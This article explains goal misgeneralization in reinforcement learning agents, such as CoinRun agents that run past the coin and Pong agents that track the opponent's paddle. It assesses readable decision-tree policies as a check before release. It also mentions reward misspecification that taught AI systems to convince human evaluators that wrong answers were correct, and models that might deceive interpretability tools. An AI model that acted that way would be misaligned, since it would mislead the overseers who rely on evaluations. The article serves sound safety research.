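# Interpretable-policy audits as a pre-deployment check for goal misgeneralization

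## What is goal misgeneralization, and what would a check before release have to do?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays competent when conditions change but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though the reward in training was correct. Researchers have studied it mostly in small video games and mazes, where it is easy to produce and see. One way to look for it before release is an interpretable-policy audit, in which someone obtains a readable version of the agent's decision rule and inspects it for signs of an unintended goal. Whether this could become a routine check depends on what goes wrong in such agents and what a check must achieve before anyone should rely on it.

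### Rewards, policies and goals

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The policy is usually a neural network with far too many parameters for a person to follow. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Because γ is a number slightly below 1, later rewards count for slightly less. At γ = 0.999, the value in the main experiment described below, a reward received after 100 steps counts for about 90% as much as an immediate one.

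Designers have an intended goal in mind and write a reward that expresses it more or less well. Training on that reward produces a policy whose behaviour an observer can often describe as pursuing something, but the procedure itself contains no goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "goal" in this descriptive sense. It counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the network contains any representation of the goal. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

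### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with moving and stationary obstacles in between. Only the coin brings a reward. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

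Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then placed them in levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reported the result, called this an objective robustness failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the same work by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, renamed it goal misgeneralization.

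An agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident, so its raw score doesn't show how completely it ignores them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The researchers attributed the small gap to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Their paper promotes a company's own remedy, but these two figures do not depend on it. In a simpler test, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

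A little variety in the coin's position during training helped a good deal. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the levels. Even at 2%, agents missed the coin and went on to the end much less often. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

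It is less clear what the original agents had learned instead. The recordings fit both "reach the end of the level" and "move right". Koch and colleagues separated the two by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through. Part of the network, called the critic, continually estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. So the agent's actions followed one wrong goal, moving right, while its value estimates followed another, reaching the wall. Someone who inspected only the estimates would have described a goal that the agent did not act on.

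### What it is not

An agent can do badly in new conditions simply because it has lost its competence. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that sees the game with altered contrast. Shah and colleagues produced both this failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles, collected penalties, and scored far worse than random movement would have.

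The reward itself can also be wrong, which researchers call reward misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Koch and colleagues distinguish this fault from goal misgeneralization by checking how the agent scores on the reward. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves in an unintended way and still scores highly, while an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly because it pursues something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about CoinRun, where the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin. Both faults can occur together, and then fixing only one would not be enough.

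The distinction matters because the usual remedies for incompetence can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of the consequences of its actions and one of the reward. Improving the model of consequences reduces blunders, but if the reward model is wrong, it also makes the agent better at planning towards the wrong goal.

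Koch and colleagues tried to turn the distinction into a calculation. For a recorded run, they compared two explanations: an agent heading for some square on a grid, and a "device" that reacts mechanically to the cell in front of it. They tested the calculation on runs they had built by hand. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run heading for the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.0674 for a run that wandered at random. But it also gave 0.9999 for a run that did everything right. The calculation recognises purposeful behaviour, but judging whether the purpose is the right one requires knowing the intended goal. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation also quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

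### Why a high training score does not settle the matter

In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs right collect the same reward, so the score does not favor either. Position is a shortcut here, a cue that correlates with success in training and that the agent relies on instead of the feature that matters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training environment but diverge badly in some other environment, then a training procedure that may return any capable agent that does best on the training objective may return one with the wrong goal.

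Training can produce a policy that follows the shortcut even when some levels distinguish the shortcut from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which a share α of the levels are revealing in this way, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the shortcut everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each revealing level, so its average return is at most α below the best. Real training stops at some policy within a margin ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the shortcut policy. With 1% revealing levels, that policy loses at most 0.01 of return in training, but it can lose more than half of the return after release if every level there is revealing and the shortcut does badly enough on them.

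This shows only that the failure can happen. The same researchers therefore trained agents in three maze games with varying shares of revealing levels. In two of the games, standard training needed about 10% before the agent pursued the intended goal, while in the third about 1% was enough. In CoinRun, 2% helped a great deal. Together, these figures suggest that no fixed share of revealing levels is safe across tasks. A designer also has to know which feature to vary.

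It is hard to guess which features of a rewarded object an agent will learn to pursue. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found roughly the opposite in their own mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some in two stages with a different object in each, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. The preferences were also consistent enough that a single score per object predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose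 more often. The agents' last training scores did not reveal these preferences.

### Reading the rule

An interpretable-policy audit examines the agent's decision rule directly. The auditor obtains a policy that a person can follow, in the form of a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program, and looks for signs of an unintended goal. This policy is either the agent itself or a surrogate, fitted afterwards to imitate a neural network that still makes the decisions.

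The case for reading the policy itself is that behavioural tests require the tester to think of the right experiment. Somebody had to think of moving the coin to expose the CoinRun agent, and of making the wall permeable to learn that the agent wasn't aiming for the wall either. Shah and colleagues say the core difficulty with adding variety to training is that developers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before release. A readable CoinRun policy that never referred to the coin's position would reveal the fault without either experiment. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), the fault was first visible in a small decision tree, and runs in a modified environment, with the goal and the hazards moved, then confirmed it.

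"Go right unless something blocks the way" is a good rule for the levels on which the agent trained, so an auditor will find it suspicious only after asking what happens if the coin is elsewhere. The auditor still has to imagine such situations, but the rule narrows the search to the cues the agent uses. The auditor also has to know the intended goal well enough to say which cues are wrong. Shah and colleagues say that interpretability in general could help developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but they warn that selecting models this way might yield ones that deceive the interpretability tools too.

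### Four demands on a release check

A pre-release check has to miss few wrong goals and raise few false alarms. Its results have to apply to the agent that will actually be deployed, and developers need the resources to run it before every release.

A team that had moved the coin and looked only at the score would have seen 59%, and might have concluded that it had a mediocre player rather than one with the wrong goal. Some wrong goals are also rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a maze, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of levels. Exactly one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Nobody yet knows how common such faults are in practice. Shah and colleagues concede that many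 published examples, including their own, were built to show the failure and so are little evidence of how often it occurs.

The rarer goal misgeneralization is, the larger the share of a check's alarms that will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 agents in every 1,000 have a wrong goal, and that a check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 18 bad agents and 98 good ones, so about five alarms in six will be false, and developers will soon learn to ignore them. Behavioural tests raise false alarms too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading competently for a line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time because it lay on the way, so they had to set their threshold for a full preference to allow for this. Someone auditing a policy by reading its rules can make the equivalent mistake by flagging a harmless cue because it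 looks irrelevant.

A check has to examine the copy of the agent that will be released, not a similar one, and has to come after the last round of training. In another of their experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and then offered each one a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others the gem, and most remained competent, though again only the seed differed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that a finding may hold for one trained copy of a model and fail for the next. Further training can also change an agent's preferences, as it did for Brown and Young's two-stage agents. If the auditor reads a surrogate, there is also the question of whether the surrogate and the agent share the fault.

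Every retrained agent needs its own audit, so the cost recurs. Training one of the CoinRun agents took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and an audit that occupied a specialist for a week would cost far more. That might be acceptable for a system that controls something dangerous, but not for a game. The cost depends heavily on the size of the readable policy. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, insist that such policies be "compact enough to read and simulate", because a person can't take in a decision tree with thousands of branches, even though it is explicit in form.

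## How is a readable policy obtained from a trained agent?

An auditor usually starts with a trained neural network and wants a readable policy that makes the same choices. The most direct method is to fit a decision tree to the network's behaviour. A developer can also build the agent with named inputs and then copy only the part that chooses actions, or train a tree from the start so that there is no network to copy. These methods give the auditor different things to read, and a fault may lie in whatever the readable part leaves out.

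A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing a feature of the current state with a number. Each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the action to take. The usual algorithm for building a tree from examples is CART (classification and regression trees). It takes a table of states with the right action for each, finds the test that best separates the actions, splits the table in two and repeats the search within each part. It never revises an earlier test, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* notes that the resulting trees are often not the best available.

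### Copying the agent's choices

The simplest way to get such a table is behaviour cloning. The trained network (the teacher) acts for a while, a program records each state it visits and the action it takes there, and CART fits a decision tree (the student) to the record.

When the student acts for itself, one mistake can take it to a state the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to go by and is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a student that errs with probability ε on the teacher's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. The cause of the compounding matters more to an auditor, who reads the tree rather than running it, because it means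 the tree's rules for states off the teacher's usual path rest on no evidence. A wrong goal is most likely to show in those states.

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger (dataset aggregation). In the first round, the teacher acts and CART fits a tree to the record as before. In later rounds, the student acts, and the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action the teacher would have chosen. CART then fits a new tree to all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the tree that did best in validation. In the experiments, a person supplied the labels for a kart-racing game and a planning program supplied them for Super Mario Bros. When the teacher is a neural network, labels are very easy to obtain because the network can give an action for any state.

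With DAgger, the reward the student loses relative to the teacher grows roughly as uTε instead of T²ε. T is the number of steps in a run, ε is the student's error on the states it visits, and u is the most reward one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over right after it. The improvement is large when the teacher can recover from any mistake, because u is then small. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u grows with T and the guarantee is no better than without DAgger.

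In practice, DAgger seems to copy trained networks better than behaviour cloning does. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, to trained networks. DAgger gave the better copies on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

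### Giving more weight to the states that matter

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. But a wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle loses the point, while a wrong move as the ball flies away may cost nothing. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, pointed out that many teachers can already tell these cases apart. A common kind of agent learns a Q-function, where Q(s,a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the teacher's policy afterwards. V(s) is the same estimate when the teacher also picks the action in s. Their method gives each state the weight

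w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a),

where the minimum runs over all the available actions. This is the most that a single mistake in that state could cost, by the teacher's own estimate.

VIPER, the version of the method for decision trees, draws a new table of examples from the pooled one, with probabilities proportional to the weights. In an invented example from a game with a paddle and a ball, the ball is about to pass the paddle in one state. Moving up has a Q value of 0.9 and moving down has −0.8, so the weight is 0.9 − (−0.8) = 1.7. In a second state, the ball is travelling away and the two moves have Q values of 0.50 and 0.48, so the weight is 0.02. If both states occur equally often in the pool, the first will appear about 85 times as often as the second in the new table. CART can be run on this table unchanged. Because the table contains many copies of the first state, a tree with room for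 only a few tests will mostly use them to get that state right.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small environment in which counting agreements with the teacher favours the wrong policy. One policy differs from the teacher in only a tiny share of states but earns no reward, and another differs in a large share but earns almost as much as the teacher. Plain agreement ranks the first policy higher, and the weighted measure corrects this. They also proved a performance guarantee for their general method, Q-DAgger. The guarantee does not extend to VIPER, a heuristic built on the same idea, because the proof requires a convex measure of error and decision trees don't have one.

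Many agents have no Q-function. Policy gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly, and for agents trained this way Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q value. A state where the agent gives two actions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 gets a weight of about 3.9. This works to the extent that the agent is decisive in states where the choice of action matters, but it may also be decisive in states where the choice matters little.

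Studies disagree on how much the weighting helps. Bastani and colleagues reported that VIPER's trees were an order of magnitude smaller than DAgger's. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees of equal size did about equally well on average. They suggest that poor Q values from their teachers, or their different kind of tree, may have removed the advantage. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees with Bastani and colleagues on size but argues that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) raises the more basic objection that the copy will perform badly if no tree approximates the teacher well. For an audit, the choice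 between DAgger and VIPER probably matters less than whether any tree of readable size can imitate the agent.

The weighting also means that a small tree may leave out habits that don't lower the agent's reward in training, because those habits get little weight. This drawback matters more to an auditor than to someone who wants a high score, because goal misgeneralization often begins as such a habit, which does no harm until conditions change.

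With any of these methods, the auditor reads a copy of the agent's policy. If the network stays in control, the copy is a surrogate, and what the auditor learns from it holds for the agent only as far as the two agree. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem because they meant their tree to replace the network and so become the agent. They proved that their tree for a toy version of Pong never loses, after the same check had found a losing case that they fixed by lengthening the paddle slightly.

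### Ordinary splits, oblique splits and programs

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether the ball is in the right half of the screen. Researchers call these tests axis-aligned splits because each one cuts the space of states parallel to an axis. They are easy to read but clumsy for comparing two features, which control tasks often require. In Pong, the agent has to know whether the ball is above or below its paddle, which depends on the heights of both.

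A tree with ordinary splits can only approximate the comparison between the ball's position and the paddle's. Suppose it divides the screen into four horizontal bands and tests which band each is in. It can determine which way to move unless both are in the same band, which happens a quarter of the time if all positions are equally likely. Ten bands would reduce that to a tenth of the time, but would need far more tests.

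An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several features against a threshold. For example, "paddle height minus ball height is greater than zero" compares the two heights in a single test. A general oblique split can combine every feature with arbitrary weights, which makes it about as hard to read as a small piece of a neural network. As a compromise, Kohler and colleagues limited the oblique splits in their method, INTERPRETER, to differences between two features. A person can still read such a difference as a distance or, if the features are the same object's position at two moments, as a movement. On the Atari games they tried, no tree with only ordinary splits came close to the neural network's score, however many tests it had.

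INTERPRETER works from an object-centric state, which lists the objects on the screen with their coordinates instead of giving the pixels. It turns a trained network into a program as follows:

1. It removes features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. In the submarine game Seaquest this cuts the number of features from 172 to 54.
2. It collects examples with Q-DAgger if the teacher has a Q-function and a fixed set of actions, and with DAgger otherwise. Each of ten rounds adds 10,000 steps of play.
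3. To each state it adds the difference between every pair of features, as if these were further features.
4. It runs CART with a cap on the number of leaves. CART still tests one column at a time, but a test on one of the added columns is an oblique split.
5. It plays the game with each of the ten trees and keeps the best.
6. It rewrites the tree as Python code, with each test becoming an if-else statement and each leaf a returned action, and merges branches that do the same thing.

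The first step is necessary because the third uses pairwise differences between features. Seaquest's 54 remaining features have 1,431 such differences, but the original 172 would have 14,706, and memory ran out without the pruning. The last step involves no learning or randomness, so the program behaves exactly like the tree. The procedure takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop processor.

Here is an invented program of the kind that INTERPRETER produces, for an agent that controls the right-hand paddle in Pong. Heights run from 0 at the bottom of the screen to 1 at the top.

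```
if Player.y - Enemy.y > 0.05:
    return "DOWN"
if Ball.y - Player.y > 0.05:
    return "UP"
return "STAY"
```

The agent moves down if its paddle is more than a twentieth of the screen above the opponent's paddle. Otherwise, it moves up if the ball is more than a twentieth of the screen above its paddle. If neither condition holds, it stays put.

An auditor who knows the game would stop at the first line. The agent is supposed to meet the ball, and its upward moves do follow the ball, but its downward moves follow the opponent. The auditor can work out what this means without running anything. Put the opponent at 0.1, the agent at 0.5 and the ball at 0.9. The first test gives 0.4, which is above 0.05, so the agent moves down, away from the ball. If the opponent's paddle always stays close to the ball in training, such a position never arises and the rule does no harm there. (Readable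 policies have exposed a dependence of this kind in real Pong agents.)

Real programs take a little more work to read. In Atari Pong, the actions named "LEFT" and "RIGHT" move the paddle down and up. INTERPRETER rescales the coordinates, so a threshold such as −0.59 doesn't correspond directly to a place on the screen. Like any tree from DAgger or VIPER, the program is a copy of the policy that will be deployed, unless the developer releases the program instead of the network.

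### Naming the inputs and copying only the last step

A tree can use only the features it is given. If the teacher works from pixels and the tree works from a list of objects, the teacher may respond to something that is not on the list, such as a flicker or a background pattern. The tree will then link the teacher's behaviour to whichever listed feature correlates with it.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots), whose decisions have to pass through named concepts. A SCoBot has three parts, and each receives only the output of the one before.

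The object extractor turns the last few frames of the game into a list of objects. Each has a category such as "ball" or "player", a position now and one frame earlier, a size, a colour and, where it applies, an orientation. The relation extractor then applies functions to these objects, such as the horizontal and vertical distance between two of them, an object's speed, or the point where one object would cross another's path. People choose these functions, and training doesn't change them. The action selector uses the resulting numbers to pick a move.

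Only the action selector learns to play. It begins as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained for 20 million frames with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method. VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree, which is easier to read but harder to train directly. A node in the tree might test whether the vertical distance between the player and the ball exceeds some number of pixels.

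Relation functions serve the same purpose in SCoBots as oblique splits do in INTERPRETER. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation functions, the agents with trees did worse on six of nine Atari games, while the agents that kept their neural network did noticeably worse on only one. A tree with ordinary splits cannot compute the distance between two positions, which a network can do in its layers.

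Because the concepts have names, a person can also delete some of them before training. Someone who thinks the opponent's position should not affect the agent's moves can remove the opponent from the list, and no rule in the tree can then refer to it. This changes what the agent learns, so it is a way to correct the agent as well as inspect it. But people can also leave out something the agent needs. In an example from Kohler and colleagues, if the oxygen gauge in Seaquest isn't on the list of objects, the agent can't learn to come up for air because of low oxygen.

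An auditor of a SCoBot reads a decision tree that imitates the agent's action selector, along with the relation functions, which are short formulas that anyone can check. The tree does not include the object extractor. This hardly mattered in the main experiments, because the OCAtari tool read the objects' positions from the game's memory almost without error. It could matter a lot with a learned extractor. If the extractor labels the wrong thing as the ball, a tree that follows "the ball" will still look correct to the auditor.

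Copying only the small network into a tree still has a clear advantage over copying a whole pixel-based agent. The small network and its tree receive the same named inputs, so the tree doesn't have to explain the network's behaviour by a cue the network never saw. If the developer lets the tree play in place of the small network, as Delfosse and colleagues did, the auditor reads the same rule that determines the actions.

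### Training the tree itself

Any copying step can lose something, so the cleanest solution would be to train a readable policy directly. Earlier methods did this by growing a decision tree during reinforcement learning, but *Iterative Bounding MDPs* points out that they could not use neural networks to help.

Decision trees are hard to train directly with policy gradient methods. These methods run the agent, check which actions turned out better than expected, and change each parameter slightly to make those actions more likely. This requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the output. In a decision tree, a small change usually has no effect. If a state has a speed of 0.6 and a test checks whether speed exceeds 0.5, moving the threshold to 0.51 doesn't change the result, which flips only when the threshold reaches 0.6. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere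 and doesn't indicate which way to move the threshold. The method also can't gradually change which feature a test uses.

A soft tree can be trained with gradients because it sends each state down both branches at once with different probabilities, so its output changes smoothly. But it is hard to read, since each test mixes many features and every leaf contributes to the decision. Researchers therefore convert it to an ordinary tree after training, which means the auditor still reads a copy rather than the trained policy itself.

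Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, keep the tree hard throughout. Their method, SYMPOL, starts with a complete tree of fixed depth, which at depth 7 has 127 tests and 128 leaves. Every test holds a score and a threshold for every feature, but when the agent acts, the test uses only the feature with the highest score. It subtracts that feature's threshold from the feature's value, applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) to the difference z, and rounds the result to 0 or 1. In the example above, z is 0.1, the function gives 0.525, and the rounded result is 1. So the agent always acts by an ordinary tree with one feature per test.

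When the method calculates how to improve the tree, it leaves out the rounding and uses the slope of the logistic function, which is about 0.25 at z = 0.1. This lets it adjust the threshold even when a small change would not have affected the action. The method treats the choice of feature the same way, so another feature's score can gradually rise until the test uses that feature instead. Researchers call this a straight-through gradient. It is an approximation because the calculation uses a slightly different function from the one that chose the action. The approximation affects only how the tree learns, so the tree that comes out of training is the same one that acted and received the rewards.

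Training trees this way is unstable because changing a test near the top sends many states down different paths. Marton and colleagues added several safeguards. As training goes on, the agent gathers more experience between updates, up to 128 times as much by the end, and the method averages each update over correspondingly more examples. The method also keeps shrinking the feature scores towards zero, so that no score gets so far above the others that a test can no longer switch features. It doesn't shrink the thresholds, because a large threshold may be correct. Removing any of these safeguards made the results worse.

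SYMPOL keeps one neural network, the critic, and uses its estimates to identify actions that do better than expected. The critic does not choose actions and is not needed after training, so an auditor reads only the tree. This is convenient because a critic's estimates can follow a different wrong goal from the agent's actions, as happened in CoinRun. After training, a clean-up step removes tests whose answers earlier tests have already determined, which makes the tree smaller without changing what it does.

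The auditor of a SYMPOL policy reads the agent itself, but that agent may perform worse than a neural network. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, SYMPOL's trees and a neural network both reached the maximum score of 500. On a simulated moon landing, the trees averaged −57, against 241 for the network. Training takes about as long as for a network, under 30 seconds for a million steps in these small environments, so the main drawback is weaker performance.

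This route also can't be used on an agent that already exists. A SYMPOL tree trained alongside a neural network isn't a reliable guide to what the network learned, since agents that differ only in their random seed can end up preferring different objects. Either one might pick up a shortcut that the other avoided.

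## Which wrong goals have readable policies exposed so far?

Few cases have been published. In two games, Pong and a small maze called DistShift, researchers read an agent's policy, suspected a wrong goal and confirmed it by changing the game. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, reading the policy revealed behaviour that differed from the intended play described in the games' manuals, but a flawed reward caused it. Researchers found nothing wrong in a few other readings.

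### Pong

In the Atari game Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins, so the final score, the agent's points minus the opponent's, runs from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots, their agents with named concepts, to play it. The SCoBots averaged 17.2, compared with 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random play, so there was no sign of a fault in their score.

They then followed the path through a SCoBot's decision tree in one game state. The action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which suggested that the agent was largely ignoring the ball. They found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a small delay. The two heights had a Pearson correlation of 99.6% over 100,000 frames of play by a random agent, sampled every tenth frame. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle will therefore nearly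 always line up with the ball too. The paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

A good player watches the opponent to aim past it, so a rule can reasonably mention the opponent. This rule looked suspicious because the agent placed its own paddle according to the opponent's position. But one path through a decision tree shows only how the agent chooses in one kind of state, not what the other branches do.

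Delfosse and colleagues tested the suspicion in NoEnemy, a modified environment where the opponent plays as usual but the agent can't see it. The SCoBots fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary neural networks that play from pixels. The game was still winnable, since SCoBots trained with the opponent deleted from their list of objects could play both versions.

This test has a weakness for the pixel-based agents, because a network that has always seen two paddles might break down when one disappears, whatever it used that paddle for. A second modified environment, LazyEnemy, avoids the problem by keeping everything visible and making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. The games' source code is not public, so Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, alter the game's memory while it runs.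 Whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, they overwrite the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. This breaks the link between paddle and ball just when the agent has to get into position.

They ran six kinds of pixel-based agent, all trained only on the ordinary game. DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN learn Q-functions, while PPO and IMPALA are policy gradient methods. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, over 30 games and three random seeds.

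| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily, even though the game should have become easier. The score of IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate network, fell by only three points, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap.

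Nobody had interpreted these six networks. The tree came from a different agent and gave researchers the idea of interfering with the opponent, but they had to run the other agents in the changed game to learn which ones shared the fault. The idea carried over well, probably because the opponent's programming offers every agent the same shortcut. But an auditor who had read the tree and assumed that all Pong agents were alike would have been wrong about IMPALA.

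Before these tests, the pixel-based agents had looked sound. Importance maps, which colour the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, highlighted the ball and both paddles for PPO and DQN agents, as one would expect of an agent that follows the ball and aims past the opponent. The opponent's paddle did matter, but the maps don't show how the network uses it, so an agent that aims past the opponent and one that copies its position can produce the same map.

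A summary of a readable policy can reassure people in the same way. INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues' method for turning networks into Python programs, produced a Pong program with six tests, one of which uses the opponent's height. The program reaches that test only when the ball is towards the opponent's side of the screen, and there the test alone decides which way the paddle moves. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's in that one test prevented the drop in LazyEnemy, which is good evidence that the test caused it. Yet when the researchers ranked features by overall importance, the ranking for Pong pointed to the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, so someone who saw only the ranking would have approved the agent.

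Quentin Delfosse and Kristian Kersting worked on both SCoBots and INTERPRETER, and the team knew which cue to look for, so this was not an independent discovery. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) also follows up the earlier finding, in a rebuilt version of Pong. Its networks receive six numbers: the heights of the two paddles and the ball's position and velocity. Training penalises connections, and pruning can then cut the network from 435 parameters to 37 without reducing its perfect average score of 21. A network that small is easy to inspect, although it is not a tree. Networks retrained without the opponent's height could still win every game, so the agent doesn't need this cue. The Pong experiments include no opponent that moves differently, so they do not show how badly the original networks would have done against one.

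It is debatable whether the Pong fault is goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the agent may not have stayed competent. An agent that loses by 15 points may be skilfully keeping level with the opponent, or it may have stopped playing well. Delfosse and colleagues take the first view and treat the opponent's position as a side-goal that matched the real one in training. The scores fit both explanations, so someone would have to check whether the agent's paddle comes to rest opposite the frozen one. The distinction matters less for a release decision, because either explanation would be a reason to hold the agent back.

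### DistShift

DistShift is a level in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for training and testing agents. The agent must reach a goal square without stepping into lava. In training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. Marton and colleagues trained a decision tree on this level with SYMPOL, their method for training trees directly. The tree solved the level consistently, with an average return of 0.939, compared with 0.951 for a neural network.

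Each test in the tree checks whether a particular object is in a particular cell of the agent's 3 × 3 view. Marton and colleagues read the tree and found that the agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty cell on its left, which in this level amounts to following the wall. The tree had no rule for finding the goal or for getting around lava that blocked the way. Following the wall was enough because the wall led to the goal.

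Marton and colleagues then placed the goal and the lava at random positions, and the agent got stuck. A tree retrained on random layouts learned to recognise the goal and walk into it, which suggests that the first tree lacked such a rule because of the levels it trained on, not because the agent's view was too narrow. Neural networks trained on the original level failed in the same way, but the researchers found this by changing the layouts, not by reading the tree.

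The evidence from DistShift is thinner than the evidence from Pong. The case study shows example layouts with the agent's path drawn in and gives no success rate. The agent also gets stuck, which makes it a less clear example of a competent agent with the wrong goal than the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. MiniGrid's designers built the level to test for misgeneralization, so anyone who knew its purpose would have thought of moving the goal. Reading the tree made the fault easy to explain but probably wasn't necessary to find it. In Pong, few people would have thought of freezing the opponent before they saw the tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, the doctoral thesis of SYMPOL's first author, retells the DistShift case, so the two accounts should count as one.

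### Kangaroo and Seaquest

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. The SCoBots that Delfosse and colleagues trained without human guidance stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys, because this earns more in total than climbing to the joey. The agents averaged 2,777 points without completing the level, not far below the human reference of 3,035. They followed the reward they were given, so this is reward misspecification. Delfosse and colleagues also attributed the behavior to an "ill-defined reward", and corrected it by adding a reward for progress towards the joey.

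Kangaroo agents may also have a wrong goal. Blüml and colleagues ran their six pixel-based agents in NoDanger, a modified environment without monkeys or coconuts, where the way to the joey is safe and reaching it still earns points. The agents had scored between 6,244 and 14,269 in the ordinary game, but none averaged more than 81 in NoDanger. If they had known how to reach the joey and merely preferred the monkeys because they earn more points, they would have gone for the joey once the monkeys were gone. Apparently they never learned to reach it. Delfosse and colleagues read a tree from a different agent, so the two findings do not prove that one agent had both faults.

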